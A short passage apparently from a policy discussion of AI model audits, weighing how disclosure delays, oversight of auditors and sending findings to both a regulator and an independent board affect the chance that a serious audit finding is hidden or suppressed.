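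Even a short delay may hide the finding when it matters most. If an agency takes 30 days to review a disputed redaction, the model will have been on sale for more than two weeks before the public can read the passage. The agency could avoid this by requiring the developer to postpone the launch during a dispute, or by immediately publishing a notice that a serious finding is under review.

An overseer of auditors wouldn't prevent the developer from hiding this finding, because it would usually inspect the audit months later. But it could deter an auditor from omitting the finding from its report, if the auditor expected someone to repeat the 50 trials.

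Sending an audit finding to a regulator and an independent board at once would make it harder to suppress. If each had a 30% chance of suppressing it, and they decided independently, there would be a 9% chance that both did. But if the same government could pressure both, that chance might be close to 30%.
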